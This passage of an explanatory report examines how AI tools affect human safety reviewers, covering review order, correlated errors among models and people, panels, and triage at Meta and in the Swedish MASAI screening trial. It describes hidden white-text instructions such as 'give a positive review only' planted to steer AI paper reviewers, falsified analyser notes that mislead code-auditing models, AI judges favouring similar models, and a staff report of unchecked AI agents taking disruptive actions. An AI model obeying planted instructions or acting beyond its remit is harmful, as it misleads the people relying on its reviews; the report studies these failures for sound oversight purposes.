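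Answering first took no measurable extra time, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But the radiologists who answered first seldom used the AI afterwards. They changed only 5 per cent of the answers that differed from the AI's, although the AI alone was more accurate than either group. For findings that needed urgent care, the order made little difference. The AI's flags led those who answered first to report 67 per cent of these findings and the other group to report 65 per cent. The researchers suggest that radiologists may have put more effort into urgent findings, which is mildly reassuring for safety review.

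### When the tool is better than the reviewer

A more recent trial used a language model that was at least as good as the people it was helping. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 doctors work through up to six written cases, based on real patients, with help from a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss diagnoses. One group could consult it from the start. The other answered first, using ordinary reference works, then gave the tool their answers and read a comparison of the two assessments.

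Doctors scored 75 per cent with ordinary references, 82 per cent when the tool came second and 85 per cent when it came first. The tool alone scored 87 per cent. The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about two points in favour of the tool coming second to nearly eight in favour of it coming first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which would affect a patient most directly, doctors scored about nine points higher when the tool came first, a statistically significant difference.

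This fits the surviving part of Siddique's model, in which starting from the tool's answer does harm mainly when the tool is worse than the reviewer. But the scores were marks out of 19 for diagnosis and reasoning, not the share of hazards found. The doctors also read a short case that contained all the facts they needed, while safety reviewers often have to notice that a fact is missing.

After doctors consulted the tool as a second opinion, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 36 per cent of cases and fell in 8 per cent. Unlike most of the veterinary radiologists, they were willing to change their minds. The GPT-4 tool may have been more persuasive because it set out where its assessment and the doctor's differed and commented on both, whereas the X-ray tool showed only a flag and a confidence score, but the trial did not test the effect of that comparison separately.

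### Does a first answer protect people or trap them?

The tool still influences people who judge first. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathologists who made their own estimates first moved them towards the AI's advice when they saw it, giving their own estimates only slightly more weight than the AI's. If two estimates are about equally reliable, a value between them is often better than either, so moving towards the advice is a problem only when people give it more weight than it deserves.

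The opposite danger is that people defend a first answer because they have committed to it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 trials in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. More confident participants were less likely to switch, with an odds ratio of 0.58 (a value of 1 would mean that confidence made no difference). The analysis controlled for whether the person and the AI were right, so accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference. The result is tentative because there were only 27 participants and the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance.

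A written first answer also creates a record that others can inspect. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers gave an answer, saw the AI's recommendation and could then revise their answer. They followed the AI less when a personnel evaluator could see how much they relied on it, an effect equivalent to overruling 14 per cent of the recommendations they would otherwise have accepted. A safety reviewer whose manager can see both versions of her assessment may have the same reason to ignore good advice. Recording her first answer without showing it to her manager might avoid this.

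People who answer first can still learn from a tool. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), participants' accuracy rose from 45.7 to 57.5 per cent after they read an AI's analysis, although their beliefs stayed the same in 59 per cent of cases. The result doesn't show whether they would have gained more by reading the analysis before answering.

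*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a procedure for professional accountants in which the software hides the AI's output until the accountant has recorded a conclusion, the main evidence for it and a confidence level from 0 to 100. The paper leaves open whether this reduces harmful reliance on the AI or reinforces a wrong first answer. Recording the evidence seems especially useful for safety review. A reviewer might rate the pump's quiet alarm "major" because a test measured it below the noise of a busy ward. If the tool then rates it "minor", she can check whether it has given her any reason to doubt that test, instead of having only the two ratings to compare.

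### Keeping the tool independent too

Person-first review can also bias the tool. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who used the tool as a second opinion pasted their own answers in with the case. Although the researchers had instructed the tool to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 per cent of a sample of these cases. When the tool did not have any doctor's answers, its list included all three diagnoses a doctor had given for the same case only 3 per cent of the time. The gap is very large, although the sample was small, with 29 cases from each group.

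Other models have the same weakness. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested models that judge material, sometimes with a label from an earlier judgement. When the label was wrong, their accuracy was 68 per cent, down from 76 per cent without it, and the share of answers that matched the wrong label rose from 11 to 19 per cent. The data accompanying the labelled material also differed in other ways, so the label may not explain the whole drop.

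Siddique's model includes this effect as the 30 per cent loss in the tool's search, but a review body can avoid most of it by running the tool on the file alone and storing the result before giving the tool anything the reviewer has written. The reviewer finishes her own list and then opens the tool's. If she also wants criticism of her reasoning, she can ask for it in a second run, which takes few extra resources. This order keeps the tool's list independent, which it would not be if she simply asked the tool what she had missed.

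When a person and a tool judge separately, settling their disagreements is likely to take the most work. Suppose they each answer 100 yes-or-no questions about whether the methods of some clinical trials could have distorted the results. The person is right on 85, the tool is right on 65, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on about 40 questions, and someone has to settle each one. They will also both be wrong on about five, and nobody will look at those again unless someone also checks a sample of the agreements. If the person and the tool tend to make the same errors, they will disagree less often, but more shared errors will go unnoticed.

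Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, plans to test tools on work of this kind. *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that will assess automated and partly automated methods for screening, data extraction and the assessment of bias within reviews. The study should be more informative for review bodies than tests with meals, because judging a trial's methods from its documents is close to what a drug reviewer does.

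### The case for tool-first review

Tool-first review is attractive mainly because it could save time. The experiments only weakly support this when the reviewer still studies the whole case. The veterinary radiologists saved no time. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors took 631 seconds per case with the tool first and 688 with it second, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers excluded doctors who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became significant.

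Larger savings come from reading less. At two minutes a page, the 600-page pump file takes 20 hours to read, while the twelve-page summary takes less than half an hour. A body that can't spare 20 hours for careful person-first review has to choose between a reviewer who skims the file and one who starts with a tool that has processed every page. In Siddique's model, tool-first and person-first review perform about equally when the engineer loses 40 per cent of her time in both, and tool-first review does better when she has even less. The model doesn't account for the length of the file, and a reviewer who finds 85 per cent of the faults in 60 pages may find a much smaller share in 600.

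Better tools also strengthen the case for tool-first review. In the trial with GPT-4, the tool alone scored higher than the doctors did without it, and newer models are more capable. A tool that found 84 per cent of hazards would pass the corrected threshold, and tool-first review would then match an engineer working alone. But a better tool improves the other arrangements too. With Siddique's other values unchanged, tool-first review overtakes person-first review only when the tool finds about 91 per cent of hazards. At that point person-first review falls behind because the engineer still rejects 30 per cent of the tool's real findings, so she fails to recover some of the 15 hazards she missed at the start. If reviewers learned to accept more of a good tool's findings, the tool would have to be better still before tool-first review came out ahead.

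A tool may also pass the threshold for some kinds of hazard and fall far short for others. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. So Siddique recommends choosing an arrangement for each activity instead of for a whole project. For the pump, a review body might let the tool compile the electrical test results and have a person check them, but ask a nurse and an engineer to list what could go wrong on a ward before either sees the tool's list.

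Where tool-first review is unavoidable, the body can still encourage independent thought. Tetteh and colleagues instructed their hazard analysis tool to stop after each section and ask the engineer what it should add, remove or explain. The tool also names areas where it may have missed hazards and asks her for more scenarios. This draws some of her attention away from checking, but the tool chooses the areas, so its prompts may not cover a kind of hazard that it doesn't recognise at all.

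*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes a stricter exercise for people who decide whether an advanced AI system is safe enough. They spend 90 minutes without automated help, using guide words such as "partial", "deferred" and "assumed" to look for unrecorded objections to the safety argument. They also write down a prediction and their confidence in it before they receive each result from the testers who try to make the system misbehave. A reviewer who had read only the summary of the pump's file could apply "partial" to the battery test and ask whether the company had tested the battery under all the conditions of use. She could then open the file and find that the company had tested it only at room temperature. This search would take far less time than reading all 600 pages, but she would still miss any fault that the guide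 words did not bring to mind.

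## Does adding an AI tool make a panel of reviewers better?

Review bodies often use several reviewers because one may catch what another overlooks, and an AI tool adds another checker at little cost. But even a tool that misses few faults helps little if the human reviewers miss the same ones, so a less accurate tool that misses different faults can be much more useful.

### When two checkers beat one

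Suppose two checkers each miss 20 per cent of the faults in a file, and the review body keeps every fault that either of them finds. If their errors are independent, a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely, and both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, of the faults. Checkers who tend to fail on the same cases have correlated errors. If each misses a share p of the faults and the correlation between their misses is r, the share that both miss is

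p² + r × p(1 − p)

The correlation between two checkers' errors, r, is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the checkers always miss the same faults. If each checker misses 20 per cent of faults and their errors are independent, both miss 4 per cent. At r = 0.5, both miss 12 per cent (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16), three times as many. At r = 1, both miss 20 per cent, so the second checker catches nothing that the first missed.

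If the first checker misses a fault, the chance that the second also misses it is the formula divided by p, or p + r × (1 − p). With independent errors this is the usual 20 per cent, but at r = 0.5 it is 60 per cent. A checker with a good overall record can therefore miss most of the faults that a particular colleague misses.

If the checkers have different miss rates, p and q, the share that both miss is pq + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)). In the infusion pump case, the reviewer misses 30 per cent of the faults in the full file and the tool misses 20 per cent. If they worked separately and their errors were independent, they would both miss 0.6 of the ten faults on average. With a correlation of r = 0.5, they would both miss 1.5, which is still half of the three she misses alone.

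Even a small correlation between reviewers' errors matters when those errors are rare. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) presents an invented audit of 1,000 medical cases in which the clinician is wrong on 9.5 per cent and the model on 7.5 per cent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.7 per cent of cases. In the example, the correlation is only 0.10, but both are wrong on 1.5 per cent, about twice as many.

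The formula assumes that the body can keep everything that either checker finds. That works for a list of faults, as long as somebody has time to examine both checkers' false alarms, but not for a verdict, because the body can't both approve and reject a pump. It has to take a vote or choose which checker to believe, and then an extra checker can make the result worse.

### How often checkers fail together

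Amoei and colleagues describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson (1986) that tested whether separate teams writing the same program would make different mistakes, as software engineers had hoped. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program a million times each. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, and even programs that have nothing else in common fail on them.

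Language models have much in common because their developers train them on similar text in similar ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would have given 33 per cent. Shared errors are a particular problem for a review body because a second tool that gives the same wrong answer appears to confirm the first.

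Buying the tools from different companies only slightly reduces how often they make the same errors. In the same study, two models from one company agreed on their errors only about two to seven percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs from different companies. The errors of accurate models were also more alike than those of inaccurate ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that accounts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Both studies used models that are now old. If the trend has continued, current models miss fewer faults, but a larger share of the faults one model misses are also missed by others.

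Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel made up only of models. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the average correlation between their errors. Here r was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would have done this less than once.

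The nine-model vote was right on 72.0 per cent of items and the best single model on 71.8 per cent. On two further sets of questions, the best model beat the vote by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included items on which people disagree, so some answers counted as shared errors may be defensible. But the result was similar for questions with clearer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84 per cent and the best single model 90.5 per cent, although 98 per cent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

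Repeated judgements by the same model are even less independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations between 0.66 and 0.97 for their errors.

People and models share fewer errors than two models do. In Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, the correlation in errors was 0.41 between a model and the combined vote of three people, and 0.60 between two models from different companies. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared people with four models at spotting fake images offered as legal evidence, and found a wider gap. The correlation between people and models can be close to zero. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), a pair of specially trained models and a majority vote of experts each judged 89 research pitches. Both were wrong on 20 pitches,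 and about 19 would be expected if their errors were independent.

The last column of this table shows what each correlation would mean for two checkers who each miss 20 per cent of faults.

| Study | Checkers | Correlation of errors | Both would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* | Experts' vote and AI | About 0.03 | 5% |
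| *Can You Trust What You See?* | People and one model | 0.26–0.34 | 8–9% |
| Shi and colleagues | Three people's vote and one model | 0.41 | 11% |
| Kohli | Models from seven families | 0.33–0.39 | 9–10% |
| Shi and colleagues | Two models | 0.60 | 14% |
| *Can You Trust What You See?* | Two models | 0.66–0.84 | 15–17% |
| *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* | One model, run repeatedly | 0.66–0.97 | 15–20% |

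The tasks differ too much to compare results across studies, and none of them is hazard analysis. But in the two studies that measured both human-model pairs and model-model pairs, the human-model pairs did better.

### When one model drafts the file and another reviews it

Shared errors matter most when the applicant has also used AI. Suppose the pump's maker drafts its safety file with a language model that misses 20 per cent of the faults an expert would have raised, and the review body's own tool also misses 20 per cent. If the two models' misses have a correlation of 0.6, the second will miss 68 per cent of the faults the first missed. This calculation treats missing a fault while drafting as equivalent to missing it while reviewing, which is only roughly right. But a review body that measured its tool's 20 per cent miss rate on files written by people could badly overestimate how well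 the tool would do on this one.

An AI reviewer may also be too generous to a related model, because it will mark a mistake as correct if it makes the same mistake itself. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark answers from 39 others without an answer key. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models that made mistakes like its own, even after allowing for how accurate those models were. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test.

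*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether it helps to have a different model review the work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), and Song used the same model to plant 150 errors in them. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions together found 43 per cent of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 57 per cent. On the tutorials, which are the closest of the three to a safety file, every arrangement with a different model as reviewer scored higher than every one with Claude reviewing its own work, but Claude did better on code.

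The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. A program decided which findings matched the planted errors, and Song couldn't check the records of Claude's reviews against Claude's raw output. The experiment therefore gives a review body some, but not strong, reason to use a different model from the applicant's. The body would first have to ask applicants which model they used.

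The second tool may also treat the first tool's output as correct. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, October 2026) tested eleven set-ups of language models that looked for security holes in short pieces of code. Each model received notes from an automatic analyser. The researchers falsified some of the notes, either by reporting a safety check that the code lacked (a false assurance) or by reporting that an existing check was missing (a false alarm).

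False assurances lowered the share of real holes that the models found by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same code. False alarms never lowered accuracy significantly and sometimes raised it, because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. One model disputed 80 per cent of the false alarms but only 28 per cent of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao instead asked it to verify each claim, it refuted about three-quarters of both kinds, so it had accepted false assurances mostly because it hadn't checked them.

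An applicant's safety file consists largely of assurances. If the pump's applicant writes that the battery met its requirements under all conditions of use, a review tool that behaves like these code auditors may repeat the statement without checking it. Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. Having a model check each claim in a separate run, then showing it which claims had failed, raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for one model. For another, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance. A review body could similarly have its tool compare each assurance with the test report behind it before anyone asks for an overall assessment. This would catch a false claim about the battery only if the file included the test report.

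Applicants could also deliberately mislead several tools at once. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes scientists who hid instructions such as "give a positive review only" in their papers, using white text that language models can read but people can't see. In the study's own test, general instructions of this kind changed a model's reviews only slightly, but instructions aimed at particular parts of the review form changed them substantially. The same hidden text could mislead a second tool reading the file. It would not mislead a person reading the printed page, so this is another way people and models fail differently.

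### Do people with AI beat the better of the two?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, even though a team ought to do better than either if people and models make different mistakes. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39.

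However, the combination tended to beat both people alone and the AI alone when people were the better of the two, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. It also did better on tasks that involved creating something than on decisions, where it did worse than the better of the two alone. For a review body, this is more encouraging for drafting letters to applicants than for judging a pump. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so few can have used anything like a current language model.

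The first exception seems to conflict with the evidence that a weak tool can make a good reviewer perform worse if they start from its list. The type of task may explain the difference. Someone who is better than the AI at choosing between given answers can often tell when to overrule it, but that skill is less useful for finding a hazard the tool never mentioned.

Newer research has not overturned the average result. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2026 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues, in which clinicians working with language models did not reliably beat the clinician or the model alone, whichever was better. Shi and colleagues give the most detailed account of why. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people recruited online, on 3,957 questions such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or a model was being deceptive. For each question they combined the answers of three people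 who had not conferred, and compared the result with a model's answer.

The people's votes were right on 62.5 per cent of questions and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3 per cent. Only the people were right on 12.7 per cent, and only the model on 15.5 per cent, so choosing correctly between them every time would have scored 78 per cent. Shi and colleagues looked for rules for making that choice across 260 combinations of data, model and confidence measure. Even the best rule for each combination, picked in hindsight, scored on average 0.3 points below the better single source.

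Giving people the AI's help beforehand didn't solve the problem. In one arrangement, people saw up to three candidate answers from the model, each with a short reason. Their accuracy fell from 37 to 21 per cent on questions the model got wrong and rose by about seven points on questions it got right. When the model's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people seldom picked the right one. On one set of questions about deception, they did so in only 11 per cent of such cases. In a second arrangement, the model split the question into parts and filled in most of them, and accuracy again fell on the questions it got wrong. On detailed plans that were unsafe, votes were right 90 per cent of the time without help, and 81 and 85 per cent with the two kinds of help.

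Shi and colleagues didn't design the comparison to prove that the help caused these changes, but the pattern matches the results of the experiments on wrong advice. With the second kind of help, overall accuracy rose by two points even though people corrected fewer of the model's errors. A review body that tracked only overall accuracy would have seen an improvement and missed the drop in corrections.

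Beating the better of the two is also a stricter test than most review bodies need. If the law or the body's own rules require people to decide, the body needs to know whether they do better with the tool than without it. In the pooled experiments, they usually did. The stricter test matters when the body could rely more heavily on either the people or the tool, for instance by letting the tool alone check that a file is complete.

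### Sharing the work with a machine

Reviewers can miss more when they know that a machine has already checked, even if they try just as hard. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek and colleagues (2023) asked 42 people to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone. The others received boards on which a robot had already marked the defects it found, but it had missed five. On average, people working with the robot found 3.3 of those five, and people working alone found 4.2.

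Both groups searched almost all of each board, took their time and rated their own effort as high. The researchers suggest that those working with the robot paid less attention to the boards. Psychologists call reduced effort in a team "social loafing", and here a manager could not easily have observed it. Time logs or records of which pages a reviewer opened might not show it either.

The robot could still be worth having. A person who finds 4.2 of five defects when working alone misses 16 per cent, and one who finds 3.3 when working with the robot misses 34 per cent. If the robot misses ten defects in 100 and people accept all the ones it marks, the pair misses about 3.4 in 100. A person alone would miss about 16, assuming the other defects are equally hard to see. Loafing roughly doubles the number the pair would miss if the person checked independently, but the pair still misses fewer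 than a person alone. If the robot missed half the defects, the pair would miss 17 in 100, about as many as a person alone.

### A whole panel with the same advice

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang et al., 2023) compared how groups and individuals used AI advice to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Groups followed the AI more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, but they were more confident when they overruled a wrong recommendation. The study gives no support to the idea that discussion alone will filter out a tool's mistakes, even though any panel member can object to a bad recommendation. The participants were not professionals, so the result may not carry over to an expert board.

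Giving everyone the same tool assessment can also make the members' errors more alike. Kohli's formula for models applies to people too. Using invented correlations as an example, five reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.8 independent votes. If they all read the same summary and the correlation rises to 0.6, they are equivalent to about 1.5. If the summary omits the battery test and nobody opens the file, all five miss it, and their unanimous approval looks like strong evidence that the battery is fine. A chair could reduce this risk by having at least one member work from the file without the summary, as in separate review.

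Another option is to have an AI argue the opposite case. Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, gave groups a language model that challenged either an AI recommendation or the majority view. They found some evidence that challenging the recommendation helped groups rely on it more appropriately, usually without much extra work.

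Such a model still has blind spots. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested whether prompts telling a model to be contrarian, correct likely human errors or use different information would make its forecasting errors negatively correlated with people's. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task achieved this, although several prompts shifted the correlation. This was a demanding test, because a panel would benefit even from independent errors. Still, the result suggests that an AI devil's advocate is better at making people reconsider a hazard someone has already raised than at finding one that everyone has missed.

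### Scientific peer review as a stand-in

The largest experiment on giving AI help to real reviewers was a randomised trial at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. A language model gave optional feedback on about 20,000 reviews. The feedback was limited to ways to improve the reviewer's draft, such as making vague criticisms more specific, and did not include a verdict on the paper. According to the summary by Zhu and colleagues, 27 per cent of the reviewers changed their reviews, which became 80 words longer, and judges found the revised reviews more informative. The reviewers also took more part in the later discussion with authors.

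These gains are real, and the reviewers made the first judgement themselves. But an informative review can still miss a paper's fatal flaw. The programmers who started from ChatGPT's drafts showed that longer reviews are weak evidence that reviewers are better at finding flaws.

Greater use of AI in peer review may make reviewers more lenient. Zhu and colleagues cite an analysis of ICLR reviews in which reviewers who wrote with AI help gave slightly higher scores than others reviewing the same paper. In their own test on 1,441 papers, GPT-5-mini agreed fairly well with human reviewers about strong papers but overrated those the humans had scored low. A safety reviewer with the same tendency would be most lenient towards the weakest submissions.

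Peer review is only a stand-in for safety review. Reviewers of papers mostly judge whether work is new, sound and interesting, and there is often no right answer to score them against. When two committees judged the same conference submissions in one test, one committee would have rejected more than half of the papers the other accepted. A safety reviewer has to find particular hazards, can demand further tests before agreeing, and may be responsible for deaths if she misses something.

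None of the group experiments described here involved a working safety board, and the closest ones leave out much of what such a board does. The people in the study by Shi and colleagues never spoke to one another, and in the groups that predicted reoffending, every member judged the same question. A drug agency's panel, by contrast, may have one toxicologist and one statistician, each responsible for a different part of the file. A good AI tool may raise the number of competent checkers for the statistics from one to two, and an extra checker helps most when there is only one. But if the same tool also writes the summary that every specialist reads, it may make the panel's judgments about the rest of the file less independent.

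## Who decides which cases a person never sees?

A panel can catch a tool's mistakes only in the cases that reach it. Review bodies with more files than their staff can review rely on triage, which means sorting cases by risk so that only some get full human review. If the body approves cases that the tool rates as low-risk without reading them, the tool's rating is the only assessment those cases get.

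Mistakes in these cases also tend to stay hidden. If the tool clears a dangerous product, nobody opens the file, and the body's records show no problem with the case.

### Meta's automated risk reviews

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, checks new features before launch for risks to privacy and for what it calls integrity risks, such as violent content and the spread of falsehoods. Until 2025, people did almost all of this work. In May of that year, the NPR article *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported, based on internal documents, that the company would soon automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments.

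Under the plan, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases receives an "instant decision" that lists the areas of risk and the requirements the team must meet. The team itself then verifies that it has met them, and launches. Under the old system, risk assessors had to approve an update before it could go out to billions of users. People would still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but the product team would decide whether to ask for a human review. On this description, nobody outside the product team would review most launches beforehand.

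Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. The company's European headquarters in Ireland would keep control of decisions and oversight for products and user data in the European Union. Allyn and Bond thought this might insulate European users somewhat, though it doesn't guarantee that a person in Ireland reads each case.

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". A former executive expected Meta to launch more products with less opposition, and so more harm to occur before anyone noticed. Another former employee called the plan almost self-defeating, because outside scrutiny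 of Meta's launches regularly finds problems the company should have taken more seriously. Katie Harbath, who spent ten years on public policy at Facebook, was more favourable, saying that a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI, with people checking it.

Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audits the automated decisions. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, complained to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, about "unfortunate mischaracterizations" by NPR. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. He confirmed that Meta uses the questionnaire and gives instant decisions, but said that people write the rules in advance and software applies them. For example, he said, software could check a new product against a set of rules on deleting data before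 a person does the final review. Anything the software flags, or that its rules don't cover, goes to a person.

Sherman's account and NPR's can both be largely true. A rule about deleting data can work equally well for a thousand products without anyone debating it for each one. But someone still has to decide whether a particular product is one of the routine cases the rule was meant to cover. If the questionnaire determines that, people have judged only the type of case, not the product itself. The company's claim that it automates only low-risk decisions doesn't answer the objection, because the critics doubt that the system can identify which decisions are low-risk.

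### What the regulator requires, and what has happened since

In 2020, an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, required Meta to carry out these privacy reviews for every new or modified product before launch and to document how it would reduce the risks. According to an FTC fact sheet, the written reviews go to an independent assessor, to Meta's chief executive and, on request, to the FTC.

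The older, mostly human process had problems too. The assessor's first report, which covered October 2020 to April 2021 and is quoted in the FTC's *Order to Show Cause*, found the foundations of an effective privacy programme in place, but also gaps and weaknesses that required "substantial additional work". Redactions hide most of the details, so the public can't tell how many risks Meta's human reviewers missed, and therefore can't tell whether the automated process misses more. The FTC's power over its settlement with Meta is also in dispute. Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that a lawyer for Meta told a federal judge that the court has exclusive jurisdiction over it.

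In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk team, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), which relays a New York Times report. People would still review high or novel risks, but AI would review low-risk updates and people would audit them later. This goes further than Sherman's example, in which a person reviewed the product at the end. Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for products, told staff that the move away from individual manual reviews had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes".

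By March 2026, Meta was describing AI as the core of the programme. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026) writes that the company conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year and wants manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default". In most cases AI does a first pass and experts double-check for accuracy. He doesn't say whether the experts check before launch or what share of cases they check, and he gives no error rates. As well as processing a questionnaire, the new system scans product proposals and code for problems while engineers are still writing them. This could catch faults that reviewers previously saw only at the end, or never.

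Evidence from elsewhere in the company is worrying but indirect. *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, The Next Web's account of a 2026 Reuters investigation, reports that major technical and security incidents rose 40 per cent in a year and that a staff post described unchecked AI agents taking disruptive actions. It does not link any of these incidents to risk review. It also reports a 36 per cent rise in new or upgraded features reaching users, which would give a smaller risk team more launches to cover.

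### The Swedish breast-screening trial

Triage by AI score has been tested best in breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists usually read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women aged 40 to 74 to that standard or to a new arrangement. In the new arrangement, a commercial tool scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

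Sánchez reports the interim results, from the first 80,033 women. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports the later results.

| Outcome | With AI score | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women called back for more tests (interim) | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False positives (interim) | 1.5% | 1.5% |
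| Radiologists' reading work | 44% less | – |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings | 12% fewer, not statistically significant | – |

With about 53,000 women in each group, the difference in cancers found was roughly 74. Screening can find cancers that would never have caused harm, so detecting more is not automatically a benefit. The panel thought the gain was real because most of the extra cancers were small but invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

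The number of interval cancers is a better measure of what a screening programme misses. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines these as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The trial set out to show only that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse. Its results support that claim, which is impressive given how much less reading the radiologists did. News reports said that AI had cut interval cancers by 12 per cent, but a fall of that size could easily be chance.

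The 44 per cent cut in reading work also shows how cautious the triage was. Under standard reading, 100 scans need 200 readings. The cut leaves 112, which is one reading for every scan and a second for about 12 of them. Because every scan kept at least one human reader, the rule could not have saved more than half the work. MASAI therefore tested lighter human review of low-scoring scans, but not clearing them unread.

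Other data suggest how many cancers a programme might miss by clearing low-scoring scans unread. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* applied two versions of a mammography tool to past Norwegian scans. With the older version, 87.1 per cent of the cancers that screening had found scored 10, and the other 12.9 per cent scored 9 or lower. A programme that cleared scans scoring 9 or lower without a reader would therefore have missed about one in eight of the cancers that its radiologists caught.

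### What carries over to safety review

A review body could copy MASAI's design by giving every case at least one human reader and adding a second for the risky ones. Before adopting the new arrangement everywhere, it could also assign cases at random to the old and new arrangements, as the Swedish researchers did. Meta has tens of thousands of reviews a year, enough for such a comparison.

The trial's measure of success would be harder to copy. A screening service eventually finds out whether it was right about most of the women it examines. The women it calls back get further tests, and many of the cancers it misses cause symptoms or turn up at the next screening. Product reviewers seldom find out whether they were right. Suppose a tool clears a feature that makes it slightly easier for strangers to find teenagers' accounts. If some teenagers come to harm, the police reports are unlikely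 to name the feature, and the company may have launched dozens of other changes in the same month. False alarms are hard to confirm too, because nobody sees whether a blocked feature would have been harmless.

Product launches also vary far more than mammograms do, and some have no precedent. A screening service takes its own mammograms, whereas in Meta's original plan the tool's information about a product came from the team that wanted to launch it.

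### Checking a sample of the cleared cases

Since the truth rarely arrives by itself, the body has to go and look for it by rechecking some of the cases that the tool cleared. Suppose the tool has cleared 9,000 cases, and reviewers pick 300 of them at random and find nothing wrong. The true rate of wrong clearances may still be above zero. If it is p, the chance that a random sample of n cases contains no wrong clearance is

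(1 − p)ⁿ

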